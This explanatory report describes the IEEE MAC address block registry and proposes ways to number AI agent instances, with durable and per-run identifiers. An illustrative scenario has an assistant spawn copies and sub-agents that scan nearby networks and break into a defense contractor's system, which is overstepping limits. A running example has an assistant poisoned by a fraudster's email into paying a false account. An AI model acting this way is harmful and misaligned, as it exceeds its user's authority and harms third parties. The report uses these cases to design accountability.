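# Giving AI agent instances unique identifiers through delegated blocks, on the model of the IEEE address registry

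## How the IEEE registry hands out address blocks

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by sending messages, running code or buying goods. One company can run thousands of agents at once, and the website or bank they deal with often cannot tell them apart or find out who is responsible for them. One possible remedy is to give every running agent its own identifier, a string that refers to one thing within a stated scope, and to issue these identifiers the way the electronics industry issues hardware addresses. A central registry would assign blocks of numbers to organisations, and each organisation would number its own agents. It is an open question how well a scheme designed for circuit boards would work for programs that start, multiply and stop within seconds.

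The hardware address scheme belongs to the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), a professional association whose standards include Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Its Registration Authority keeps the records. The IEEE says it "assigns unambiguous names to objects" and makes the assignments available to anyone interested.

### The purpose of a MAC address

A media access control (MAC) address is a number that identifies a network interface, such as a laptop's Wi-Fi chip, on a local network. It is usually 48 bits long and is written as six pairs of hexadecimal digits, with each pair representing eight bits, or one octet. IEEE's *Finding the Right MAC Address for Your Business* gives the example 80:7B:85:FE:10:95.

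Data crosses an Ethernet or Wi-Fi link in packets called frames, and an ordinary frame carries the addresses of its sender and intended receiver. A switch, the box that joins the cables of an office network, records the sender's address on each incoming frame and the socket the frame came in through. When a frame for that address later arrives, the switch sends it out only through that socket.

If two devices on a network have the same address, the switch overwrites its record of where that address is each time one of them transmits, and traffic meant for either goes to whichever transmitted last. Connections stall or drop, apparently at random, and the fault is hard to find because each device works well alone. Wilderness Labs' *MAC Addresses*, a hardware maker's guide for its customers, gives preventing such conflicts as the reason for having unique addresses.

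Duplicate addresses cause trouble only within a single network, because a router strips off the frame, including its MAC addresses, before it passes the data on to another network. Two devices with the same address in Lagos and Oslo therefore don't conflict. But a manufacturer can't know where its products will end up or which devices will share a network with them, so the safe course is to make every address unique worldwide. That takes coordination among companies that compete with one another or have never heard of one another.

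Xerox, where engineers developed Ethernet, coordinated the addresses at first. The IEEE took over in 1986, according to *IANA Considerations and IETF Protocol and Documentation Usage for IEEE 802 Parameters*, a guide by Eastlake, Abley and Li to how Internet standards use these numbers. Xerox's early role still shows in the list of holders, where it has 00-00-00, as Electronic Design points out. A committee of the board of governors of the IEEE's standards arm now oversees the Registration Authority, and anyone may apply to the Authority for a block.

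### Prefix, suffix and the three block sizes

The IEEE assigns an organisation a prefix, which is the leading part of an address. The organisation, called the block holder, fills in the remaining bits, the suffix, for each device it makes. All the addresses that share the prefix make up a block, and the IEEE does not sell single addresses. Under this system of delegated assignment, the holder needs nobody's permission to number another device, and the registry deals with each company once or a few times rather than with every device. IEEE's *MAC Addresses* refers to billions of devices that will need to communicate, so delegation greatly reduces the registry's work.

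Uniqueness then depends on the IEEE never assigning a prefix twice and on each holder never using a suffix twice. The first condition keeps addresses from different holders distinct, and the second does the same for addresses from a single holder. Because blocks come in several sizes, the IEEE must also ensure that no holder's prefix forms the beginning of another holder's longer prefix. Otherwise the larger block would contain the smaller one, and two companies could produce the same address even if neither used a suffix twice.

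There are three sizes, which the IEEE calls MA-L, MA-M and MA-S, for large, medium and small.

| Block | Prefix bits | Suffix bits in a 48-bit address | Addresses | Suffix bits in a 64-bit address | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-L | 24 | 24 | 16,777,216 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |
| MA-M | 28 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 36 | about 68.7 billion |
| MA-S | 36 | 12 | 4,096 | 28 | 268,435,456 |

A suffix of *n* bits gives 2^*n* addresses, and the lengths of the prefix and suffix always add up to the full address length. One purchase covers both address lengths, since the same prefix can begin a 48-bit address (formally an EUI-48, for extended unique identifier) or a 64-bit one (an EUI-64). FireWire, Zigbee and some other types of link use the longer form. The 24-bit prefix of a large block is called an organizationally unique identifier (OUI), but many people still use "OUI" for the prefix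 of any MAC address, which causes trouble in lookups.

The steps between block sizes are uneven. A medium block holds 256 times as many addresses as a small one, while a large block holds only 16 times as many as a medium one. A company that expects to build 5,000 devices needs more addresses than a small block holds, but will use less than 1% of a medium block.

For many years, according to a 2014 IEEE draft, a manufacturer could create these addresses only with a 24-bit prefix, so a workshop that needed 300 had to buy 16.7 million. The IEEE first addressed this with the Individual Address Block. It set the first 36 bits of each address, using one of its own 24-bit prefixes (00:50:C2, and after September 2012 40:D8:55) followed by 12 bits of its choice, and left the last 12 to the buyer. The small block replaced the Individual Address Block on 1 January 2014, though existing holders may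 keep using their numbers until they run out.

Holders can divide their blocks again. IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, manages the number registries behind Internet protocols and holds the 24-bit prefix 00-00-5E. Eastlake and colleagues list what it has assigned from that block so far: 256 addresses for a protocol that lets a standby router take over from one that has failed, 256 for sample addresses in manuals, and several other parcels. Each parcel must contain a power of two addresses and start at a multiple of its size, so that its addresses all share a longer prefix. An expert reviews any request for up to 65,536 of the 48-bit addresses. Larger requests also need approval from the group that steers Internet standards, and makers of network interfaces may not use IANA's block to avoid buying their own. These rules apply only to IANA's block. Another holder might track its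 assignments in a spreadsheet, and the addresses would be just as good as long as the spreadsheet was right.

### The group bit and the universal/local bit

Two bits in the first octet have a fixed meaning. The lowest, the group bit, is 0 in an address for a single interface and 1 in an address for a group of receivers, such as several screens receiving the same video stream. IANA's large block therefore contains 16,777,216 addresses for single interfaces, which begin 00-00-5E, and as many for groups, which begin 01-00-5E because the group bit is set.

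The next bit up is the universal/local bit. A 0 marks a universal address, which starts with an IEEE-assigned prefix and is controlled by the holder of that prefix. A 1 marks a local address, which a network's administrator can choose freely and which needs to be unique only on that network (an optional IEEE plan divides local addresses into four groups). A block holder has no special authority over local addresses, even one made by flipping the universal/local bit of an address in its block.

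The second hexadecimal digit of an address contains both bits. An odd digit means a group address. A 2, 6, A or E means a local address for one interface, and a 0, 4, 8 or C means a universal address for one interface. The specimen address above starts with 80, so it is universal and belongs to a single interface.

The IEEE fixes two of the 24 bits in a large block's prefix, and the other 22 allow 4,194,304 such prefixes. *OUI registrations by block size*, a commercial lookup service's running count, lists 36,835 large-block registrations, less than 1% of the possible total.

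Since the start of 2014, the IEEE has offered the Company ID (CID) to organisations that need a number to identify themselves in a protocol but make nothing that needs an address. A CID is 24 bits long, like an OUI, and can be used in most places where a standard calls for an OUI. It can't be used to generate universal addresses, because its universal/local bit is set to 1. IEEE's *Company ID (CID)* gives the purpose as slowing the consumption of OUIs. Few organisations seem to have obtained one, since the lookup service lists only 198 CIDs.

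### One small block, from application to lookup

Suppose a six-person firm has designed a sensor board and hopes to sell 3,000. It first searches the IEEE's public list to check whether it or its parent company already has a block. If neither does, the firm opens an account, applies for a small block and pays. The IEEE emails a tracking number and processes the application within seven business days of receiving the money, unless there is a problem with the form or payment. The firm can't request a particular number. The IEEE updates the public list once every 24 hours, so the firm's name may take a day to appear.

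maclookup.app's *MAC Address Lookup* lists 8C:1F:64:5B:D as a small block held by MPT-Service project and registered on 2 June 2023. The prefix has nine hexadecimal digits, or 36 bits. Its first octet, 8C, is 1000 1100 in binary, so the group bit and the universal/local bit are both 0. The remaining three digits, from 000 to FFF, form the suffix.

The holder of this prefix can give the first board 8C:1F:64:5B:D0:00, the second 8C:1F:64:5B:D0:01, and so on up to 8C:1F:64:5B:DF:FF. Wilderness Labs tells its customers to write the address to the device after assembly. Nobody reports these assignments to the IEEE. The prefix holder keeps its own record of the suffixes it has used, and only that record prevents it from using one twice.

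A network administrator who finds an unfamiliar device with the address 8C:1F:64:5B:D0:2A can't identify its manufacturer from the first six digits (24 bits), 8C:1F:64, because the address comes from a small block. The IEEE divides some 24-bit prefixes into 4,096 small blocks or 16 medium ones, so as many as 4,096 unrelated companies can share the same first six digits. A search on those digits alone returns the registry as the holder. Netify's *IEEE*, a page from a company that catalogues network data, lists "IEEE Registration Authority" as the holder of one such prefix, 3C:DC:03.

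A lookup that works goes through the address in this order:

1. Read the universal/local bit. If it is 1, stop, because the address has no block holder behind it. Many phones and laptops fall out here, since they use random local addresses for the sake of privacy.
2. Read the group bit. If it is 1, set it to 0 before searching, so that 01-00-5E leads to the holder of 00-00-5E.
3. Search for the first nine digits among the small blocks and the old Individual Address Blocks.
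4. If that finds nothing, search for the first seven digits among the medium blocks, and only then for the first six among the large ones.

The last two steps follow the rule of using the longest matching prefix. For the administrator's device, the nine-digit search finds 8C:1F:64:5B:D and its holder, so the administrator doesn't need the six-digit entry.

Programmers can easily get this rule wrong. IEEE's *Registration Authority* offers the public listing as a separate download for each registry, and a program that loads only the large-block file will return the wrong name for every small and medium block. The lookup service lists 36,835 large-block registrations, 5,798 medium ones, 6,476 small ones and 4,578 of the old individual blocks. A six-digit lookup would therefore miss the true holder in about 31% of all registrations, though the share of devices affected must be much lower, since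 the large blocks have room for so many more. IEEE's *MAC Address Block Medium (MA-M)* states that applications should make no assumptions about the first 24 bits.

### Fees, thrift and transfer

The IEEE charges a one-time fee for each block. IEEE's *MAC Address Block Small (MA-S)* lists a price of $910, the matching IEEE sheet for medium blocks lists $2,155, and IEEE's *MAC Address Block Large (MA-L)* lists $3,585. Holders who want to keep their names off the public list also pay a yearly fee.

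| Block | One-time fee | Yearly fee for confidentiality | One-time fee per 48-bit address |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-S | $910 | $1,465 | 22 cents |
| MA-M | $2,155 | $2,720 | 0.2 cents |
| MA-L | $3,585 | $4,140 | 0.02 cents |

Prices have risen gradually. The Wilderness Labs guide still lists $685 for a small block, and an earlier English version of IEEE's large-block sheet lists $3,375. A page of about the same age as that sheet lists a Company ID at $855.

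The last column of the table shows that the fees favor large blocks, even though the IEEE worries about running out of addresses. A large block holds 4,096 times as many addresses as a small one but costs less than four times as much. A company that looked only at the price per address would always buy the large block, and the extra $2,675 is negligible for a big manufacturer. The fees therefore do little to conserve addresses, so the IEEE has to rely on advice and rules.

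The IEEE Registration Authority "encourages" applicants to request the smallest block that will meet their needs. For example, it recommends a medium block for a company that plans to make or distribute 500,000 devices. Nothing on its fee sheets requires applicants to prove how many devices they will build.

A holder must use 95% of a large or medium block before the IEEE will issue another, and must finish the old block before starting on the new one. For a large block, 95% is about 15.9 million addresses. The fee sheets, including the one for small blocks, require a letter on company letterhead in which the applicant promises not to ship products under the new block until it has shipped at least 95% of the old one. The application form also has a space for the percentage used. The applicant supplies all of this evidence. Companies may not take a separate block for each product or factory,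 the IEEE presses parent companies and subsidiaries to share, and it says it rarely grants exceptions.

The supply of 48-bit numbers was already a concern in early 2000, when Jim Carlo, then chair of the IEEE committee responsible for Ethernet and related technologies, circulated draft guidelines to limit their use. The guidelines would have required some new applications, including those that identify "distinct hardware instances", to use 64-bit numbers instead. A quarter of a century later, under 1% of the possible large-block prefixes are registered, so the concern looks overdone, although the smaller blocks and the 95% rule may partly explain the low figure.

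Only the IEEE can distribute assignments, so a holder may not sell its block. If another company buys the holder, though, the block can pass to the new owner. The IEEE changes the name on the public list only after it receives a press release or other details of the change, so a holder that neglects the paperwork can stay on the list under a name that no longer exists. Holders on the public list also get no yearly bill, so the IEEE can't learn from an unpaid one that a company has closed.

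A company can keep its name and address off the list by paying a yearly confidentiality fee, which for all three block sizes is higher than the one-time price of the block. The IEEE has charged this fee since December 2003. The prefix still appears on the list, so anyone can see that it is taken, but the word "PRIVATE" replaces the company's name and address. Electronic Design remarks that trying to trace an address to its owner could then be futile.

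### The limits of the registry's records

For each block, the IEEE records the prefix, the organisation's name and address, and a contact there. If the organisation has asked for a second block, the IEEE also has the organisation's own estimate of how much of the first it had used. The IEEE invoices the customer for a private block but does not publish the customer's name.

The IEEE's records cover only prefixes, so it cannot tell the administrator whether the firm ever made a board with the address 8C:1F:64:5B:D0:2A, who bought it or where it is now. The IEEE lists preventing duplicate MAC addresses among the Registration Authority's main goals, but it can prevent duplication only of prefixes. If a factory mistakenly writes the same suffix to two boards, the registry's records don't show the error, which comes to light only if both boards end up on the same network. Nor do the records show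 when someone sets a laptop to send frames under the board's address.

To trace an address to an owner, the administrator has to ask the block holder. The holder may not have recorded which distributor took which boards, and the distributor's customer may have resold them.

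## Deciding what counts as one agent instance

A company that wants to number its AI agents first has to decide what counts as one agent. The firm with the sensor boards can skip this step because each board is a separate object that nobody can turn into two. It knows how many suffixes it needs because it can count the boards as they come off the line.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant, a future version of Claude, speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out small, cheap agents to probe the router and survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent in the group used default passwords to get into a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises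 the Claude build that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

The number of agents is uncertain because of how agents are built. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that turns one stretch of text into another. A surrounding program, the harness, gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its last action, then carries out the next action the model calls for. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time. Thousands of agents can share the same weights, and a single conversation can move among chips in different data centers, so there is no physical object to number. Anyone who copies the text in an agent's context window has a second agent with the same past.

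### Candidate units, from coarse to fine

Suppose an importer uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers, and the assistant sends $8,000 to a fraudster. The bank wants to know what went wrong and what to block. The identifier the bank sees could belong to at least six different things.

| Unit | In the importer's case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, which many other companies also use | Could every agent built on this model have the same fault? |
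| Product or configured agent | The payments assistant as its vendor sells it, with standard instructions and tools | Did the vendor's setup cause the fault? |
| A user's long-lived assistant | The importer's own assistant, with its notes on suppliers and its permission to pay them | What has this agent done before, and what may it do? |
| Session | Tuesday's conversation about overdue invoices | What had the agent read and been told when it paid? |
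| Process | The program running on one server | What must an operator stop, and where? |
| Sub-agent | A helper that the assistant started to look up bank details | Which part of the job went wrong? |

If the bank blocks the model, it shuts out the customers of many companies that did nothing wrong. If it blocks Tuesday's session, the assistant can open another on Wednesday with the same false bank details in its notes. Blocking the long-lived assistant stops the payments, but an investigator can't find the message that caused the mistake from the assistant's number alone, because it may have held hundreds of conversations that month.

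Engineers who write Internet standards have run into the same difficulty with OAuth, a protocol that lets one service act on a user's account at another. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion about it at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but engineers have not always been precise about whether it refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that people want to identify agents for reasons such as liability, security and better service, and may need very different information for each. A bank, for example, might only need proof that someone with authority approved a payment.

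Arbel and colleagues draw a related distinction between "thin" identity, which links an agent's action to the human who answers for it, and "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They compare the problem to a pair of identical twins. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets her way, punishing one is useless and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

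A registry can help with thin identity but not thick identity. Copies of an assistant may share one goal or develop different ones, and nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably from its weights. Behavior is a poor guide too, since two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals. A block holder therefore has to count instances by events it can observe, such as the start of a session.

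Some software already numbers agents this way. Microsoft's *Agent Identity and Lifecycle* describes a system that runs groups of agents and gives each one an identifier made of a type and a key. A code-review agent might have the type "code_reviewer" and take its key from the review request's number, so that each request gets its own instance. When a message arrives for an identifier, the system creates the matching instance if it doesn't already exist. The identifier is an address for messages and can exist before the agent does.

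### A context window and an initial user

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define an instance as "an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an (initial) user". For most purposes, they write, one can think of it as a chat session with a chatbot.

They chose this unit because an agent's behavior depends heavily on what people have told it. Two customers of one product can give it opposite instructions, and an attacker can hijack one conversation without affecting the others. The results of a safety test of the whole product have to hold for every customer, whatever they type, whereas a record of malfunctions in one conversation is useful mainly to whoever deals with that conversation next.

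The paper's Appendix A gives a more general definition. A system is a model together with the software that runs it. An instance begins when someone loads a system for a user, and it consists of that user and the interaction history that follows. The user may be a person, a group or another program, so a sub-agent with its own context counts as an instance whose user is the agent that started it. By this definition, the Claude assistant and its seventeen copies are eighteen instances, whether or not they share a goal.

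Instances defined this way are causally independent by default. One affects another only if they exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account. A bank can therefore judge an instance by its own record and ignore the records of other instances. Chan and colleagues concede that this independence can fail, for example if two instances run on one chip and a calculation error in one disturbs the other.

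Their sample identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. All instances of a system share the first part, much as all boards in a block share a prefix, but here the shared part identifies a product rather than a block holder.

### Rulings on copies, branches and combinations

A new chat is the easy case. The user presses a button, the deployer sees it, and the deployer issues a new identifier.

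Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the deployer keep the old identifier when a user reopens a saved conversation, because earlier incidents and context still help explain what the instance does. A deployer that prefers a new identifier should link it to the old one.

But saved messages may not be enough to bring back the same agent. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments on long-running agents with assigned personas. Each persona depends on a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer places before the conversation. An agent could seem to resume a conversation appropriately but, when asked who it was, answer as the underlying model. The experiments covered one model family and one deployment setup, so it is unclear how common the failure is. Still, a deployer that keeps the old identifier should check that it has restored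 the system prompt as well as the messages.

Regenerating an answer creates a branch. Suppose the importer asks for a letter to a supplier, asks for another version, and then continues from both. The two conversations share a past, but from then on neither affects the other. Chan and colleagues would give each its own identifier, with a link to the common ancestor. They treat a copied context the same way when a second user takes it over. Under a strict reading of this rule, every press of "regenerate" creates a new instance, even if the person never looks at the first answer again.

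A composite is a new instance made from existing ones. In the paper's example, software sets two users' instances to debate each other and sends the result to both users. The composite gets a new identifier linked to those of its parts, because each user can keep using the original instance separately. Deployers can apply this rule only to combinations they run themselves, because they won't notice if a user combines the output of two instances in the user's own program.

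Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, changes the system and not just one conversation. Chan and colleagues therefore give the system part of the identifier a new value and link it to the old one. They do the same when a deployer changes the model behind a product, so ChatGPT has different system identifiers when running on GPT-4 and on GPT-3.5.

The links between instances matter more than the exact boundaries between them. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that they could equally have counted the shared past as part of the new branch. An investigator finds the same information either way, as long as the identifier leads back to the ancestor.

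### Four cases that strain the definition

Many assistants now keep notes from one conversation to the next, but Chan and colleagues state that their main definition of an instance leaves memory out. Suppose that on Monday the importer's assistant read an email from the fraudster, who was posing as a supplier, and saved the "new" bank details. On Tuesday a new session read the notes and paid into that account. The two sessions are separate instances, so if the bank looks up Tuesday's identifier, it finds a clean record and an agent that followed its own notes. One could treat the notes as a shared object, like the bank account, through which one instance affects another. That preserves the definition, but the instances are no longer independent, and independence was the main reason for choosing this unit. The bank also needs an identifier for whatever stores the notes.

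When a different model is swapped in mid-task, the context and the user stay the same, so by the definition this is still one instance. However, the system part of its identifier changes with the model. Some products send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model, so the identifier could change repeatedly within a single conversation.

Philosophers also disagree about this case. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. On this "thread view", the entity survives a change of model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues for the "virtual instance view", that the individual is one model running on one conversation, so a conversation that switches models involves more than one individual. A registry can be built without settling this question, because an investigator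 wants to know both that the conversation was continuous and which model decided to pay, and the deployer can record both.

**Continuing from a summary.** A long job can outgrow the context window. The harness then has the model summarise the work so far and starts a new window with the summary at the top. This creates a new instance if an instance is a context window, but the old one arguably continues if an instance is a history of interaction, as in Appendix A. The difference matters in practice because summaries leave things out. For example, an instruction never to pay a new account without phoning the supplier might be in the first window but missing from the second. Someone investigating a payment would therefore need to know which window it was made from.

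Users can make the same handover by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, which leaves the deployer with no link between the two. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could look for similar text across a user's instances, but they think this is invasive and may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

**One agent on several machines.** This can mean two things. In the first, the computation for one conversation is spread over many chips or moves between them. Nothing has been copied, so the definition rightly counts one instance. *Where is the Mind?* points out that no single piece of hardware neatly matches one conversation, which is also why the process is a poor unit for a registry.

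In the second case, an operator starts the same agent from the same saved state on three servers, and all three run at once. Their contexts diverge with the first message, so they are three branches. The importer may still think of them as "our assistant", with one set of notes and one spending limit. If the limit is $10,000 a day and each copy tracks it separately, together they can spend $30,000 a day. The bank can enforce the limit only if it knows that the three instances belong to one agent.

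### The case for an identity that outlasts sessions

Three of the four cases need a unit that lasts longer than a session, and some researchers would make that the main unit. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues that an agent should remain recognisable and accountable when its session or machine changes, and that tying its identity to an IP address, a device or a model instance makes that identity depend on temporary conditions. *Synergy* (2026) bases a similar argument on trust. If identity ends with the session, an agent can't build up a track record, so other agents have to rely on what it claims about itself.

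*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the lasting part of an agent as *P* = (*I*, *M*, *B*), where *I* is a record of its identity, *M* is its private memory and unfinished work, and *B* is its "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness, the host machine and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent are all replaceable. When an agent moves to a new model or machine without other changes, *I* and *B* stay at the same version, while *M* may grow but must descend from the earlier memory by a recorded path. An owner can also change the code or the identity record under set rules, and the agent then continues as a new version of itself. An independently governed copy is a new agent.

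Zhao and Zhao tested the idea on an established agent of their own. It moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and the numbers assigned to 22 past tasks all survived. In a supervised study, all five round trips between Codex and another system succeeded at the first attempt, though the tasks were simple sums and an operator passed messages by hand. The results show that an agent's records can survive a change of model, but Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards.

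Zhao and Zhao point out that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies contain the same durable identifier, so the identifier can't show which copy is entitled to continue. Their system keeps a counter that goes up at each handover, and cooperating programs reject commands from a copy with an old count. Outside services such as Slack and Telegram don't check the counter, however, so a stolen copy with working passwords could keep acting. Zhao and Zhao also leave open how copies that are meant to run together should merge their memories.

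A durable identifier and a session identifier can have different scopes. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) distinguish local identifiers from global ones. A local identifier tells agents apart within one domain and may mean nothing outside it, while a global identifier works anywhere on the Internet. They recommend a way to get from the global identifier to the local one, so that the agent's home domain can, for instance, confirm that the agent exists. A block address already provides this, because its suffix is the local identifier. Similarly, a session number needs to be unique only within its agent, provided that everyone quotes the agent's number with it.

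### Humanoid robots still have bodies to number

The hardware model applies almost unchanged to humanoid robots, which China has begun to number. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a 29-digit code launched in Beijing. The first two digits identify the country, the next four the manufacturer, the next six the product model, and the last 17 are the individual robot's serial number. More than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies already have codes. The rules are so far only group standards, but mandatory national standards are in preparation.

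A robot's parts can change, as an agent's can, but a workshop has to change them one at a time. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, explains that the code must stay the same for the robot's whole life. A repair firm needs permission from the party that manages the robot before replacing a key component, and must then link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. The code always belongs to one body, and a passer-by can scan the code with a phone.

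The code identifies the robot and its manufacturer, but not the software in control. If a robot injures someone the day after an update, the investigator still has to find out what was running on it at the time. For an agent made only of software, the running software is all there is to identify.

### Separate numbers for the durable agent and the run

A workable rule is to number both durable agents and their runs. A durable agent is anything that keeps its own memory, permissions or credentials between sessions under the control of one owner. A run is a single line of activity with one continuous context and one declared setup of model, instructions and tools. An agent instance is one run of one durable agent, and its full identifier contains both numbers.

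If a product routes questions between two models, the deployer can declare both at the start and log which one gave each answer, so that routing doesn't create new runs. The outcomes for the other cases follow.

| Event | Durable agent's number | Run's number |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a new chat with the same assistant | Same | New |
| The deployer reloads a saved session with the same setup | Same | Same |
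| The user continues from both of two answers | Same | New for the second branch |
| The deployer fine-tunes or replaces the model | Same | New |
| A summary passes to a fresh context window | Same | New |
| The computation moves to other machines | Same | Same |
| The owner runs three copies at once | Same | A different one for each copy |
| Someone takes a copy and runs it independently | New | New |

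A sub-agent that exists only for one task gets a run number under the durable agent that started it, along with a link to the parent run. If it acquires memory or permissions that outlast the task, it needs a durable number of its own. The same test applies to composites. Nothing persists after a one-off chat with no memory, so the block holder can file all such chats under one reserved number. A bank that sees this number will know there is no track record to consult.

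This scheme treats fine-tuning and model changes differently from Chan and colleagues, who include the system in the identifier. Here, the vendor records the model version for each run instead. The importer's assistant keeps its number when the vendor upgrades the model, so the bank doesn't have to approve it again, though it may want to know about the upgrade. If a model later turns out to be faulty, the vendor can search its records for every run that used it.

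The bank would attach the spending limit, the approval to make payments and the history of complaints to the durable agent's number, and would block that number to stop the payments for good. It would use the run's number to halt a misbehaving session while the importer's other sessions carry on, and to ask the vendor what the agent had read before it paid. A complaint should quote both numbers. An investigator could then use the number of Tuesday's run to find the payment and the notes behind it, and the durable agent's number to find Monday's run, in which the fraudster's email arrived.

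The owner still decides when one durable agent ends and another begins. An importer whose assistant has a bad record could copy its memory into a "new" agent and ask for a new number. Under the rule, it would be the same agent because it has the same memory and owner, but the bank would see only a number with no history.

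## Sizing the blocks and choosing a number format

The size of the block a company needs for its AI agents depends on how fast it uses numbers and how long the block has to last. A firm that makes circuit boards can estimate its sales and buy a block to match, but a company that runs agents has to number every run, and a popular service may start more runs in an hour than the firm sells boards in its lifetime.

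If the holder never uses a suffix twice, a block lasts for

*T* = 2^*s* / *r*

where *s* is the number of suffix bits and *r* is the number of new instances per unit of time. Suppose a deployer starts a billion instances a day, or about 11,600 a second. A small IEEE block, with 12 suffix bits in a 48-bit address, would last about a third of a second. A medium block would last 91 seconds and a large one 24 minutes. A large block in the 64-bit format has 40 suffix bits and would last about three years.

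### Usage figures and block lifetimes

The billion is an assumption. Most published figures are for projects or sandboxes (the isolated virtual computers in which many agents work). One agent may use several sandboxes or none, but these figures give a rough idea of the rates. InfoQ (2026) reports that Lovable, a service that builds software with AI, supports more than 200,000 new projects a day. Google Cloud advertises a service that can launch up to 300 sandboxes a second on each cluster of machines.

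| Suffix bits | IEEE block | 200,000 a day | 300 a second | 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | MA-S, 48-bit | 29 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 20 | MA-M, 48-bit | 5 days | 58 minutes | 91 seconds |
| 24 | MA-L, 48-bit | 84 days | 16 hours | 24 minutes |
| 28 | MA-S, 64-bit | 3.7 years | 10 days | 6.4 hours |
| 36 | MA-M, 64-bit | 941 years | 7.3 years | 69 days |
| 40 | MA-L, 64-bit | 15,000 years | 116 years | 3 years |

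About 39 of Google's clusters, launching sandboxes at full speed, would start a billion a day. A consumer product may soon reach that rate. In *Daytona, a startup building the 'agentic cloud,' valued at $1 billion* (Kahn, 2026), the head of the sandbox company Daytona says that Muse, Meta's personal agent, has a separate computer for every chat, and he estimates the cost of serving 100 million users. If each of those users opened ten chats a day, Muse alone would reach a billion a day.

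At that rate, the deployer would use up 60 large blocks a day, which would cost about $215,000 at the IEEE's current price. It would also have to send the IEEE a letter every 23 minutes to certify that it had used 95% of the latest block. The IEEE takes days to process an application, whereas Daytona says it can have a sandbox ready in 60 milliseconds.

The 48-bit format as a whole would last much longer. After the group bit and the universal/local bit, 46 bits remain, which gives about 70 trillion universal addresses for single interfaces. One deployer starting a billion instances a day would need 193 years to use them all. Shortages come much earlier because a holder that uses up its block can't draw on the unused numbers in anyone else's.

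### A burst of 10,000 agents

Average rates can hide sudden peaks. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A small block holds 4,096 numbers, so this job would have needed three.

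Even 10,000 is too low if every run gets its own number. OpenAI moved the agents to a newer version of its model partway through, and a change of model starts a new run. The work on the problem also produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If the 10,000 agents wrote most of them, each wrote around 13 million. With a context window of a million tokens, each agent would have started a fresh window at least a dozen times, so the job would have used something like 130,000 run numbers, which would still fit in a medium block.

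Another group in the same project solved a related problem with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours. A small block would have been enough for that group. The two jobs differed a hundredfold in size, and OpenAI decided to put most of its agents on the larger one only after seeing the result of the smaller one, so it could hardly have told a registry in advance what block size it would need.

### Longer suffixes

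Adding one bit to the suffix doubles the life of a block, so the cure for running out is cheap. Turning the formula around gives the number of bits a holder needs:

*s* = log₂(*rT*), rounded up

Numbering a billion instances a day for a century takes 46 bits. A thousand times as many would take 56 bits. A 64-bit suffix takes up only eight bytes and would last about 50 million years at a billion instances a day.

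Some spare bits are worth having because usage can grow quickly. Google Cloud reports that the number of agent sandboxes on its service grew more than 16-fold in less than five months. Growth of that size uses up four bits and would cut the life of a 40-bit suffix from three years to 69 days for the deployer that began at a billion identifiers a day. Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026), in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, introduce another Google service built to run hundreds of millions of agents.

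### Unique numbers without a registry

If numbers are long enough, a deployer may not need a registry to keep them unique, because it can pick them at random. Software developers already do this with the universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit number that any computer can generate for itself. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)*, by Davis, Peabody and Leach, sets out the Internet standard. Version 4, the random kind, has 122 random bits and six fixed bits that identify the kind of UUID. A machine can generate 10 million or more UUIDs a second, so it could number a day's billion instances in under two minutes.

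Two random numbers can coincide, and the chance is easy to estimate. Among *n* numbers there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair of *b*-bit numbers matches with a chance of 1 in 2^*b*. The chance of at least one match is therefore roughly

*p* = *n*² / 2^(*b*+1)

as long as the result is well below one. This is the same reasoning that explains why two people in a group of 23 are as likely as not to share a birthday.

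A billion version 4 UUIDs a day for a century makes about 3.7 × 10¹³ numbers. With *b* = 122, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 8 billion that any two of them are the same. With a random 24-bit suffix, the length in a large IEEE block, the chance of a collision reaches one half after about 4,800 draws, which the deployer would make in less than half a second at the same rate. (The simple formula gives 4,096 draws, because it overstates the risk when *p* is large.) Random numbering is therefore safe in a UUID but unworkable inside a 48-bit address.

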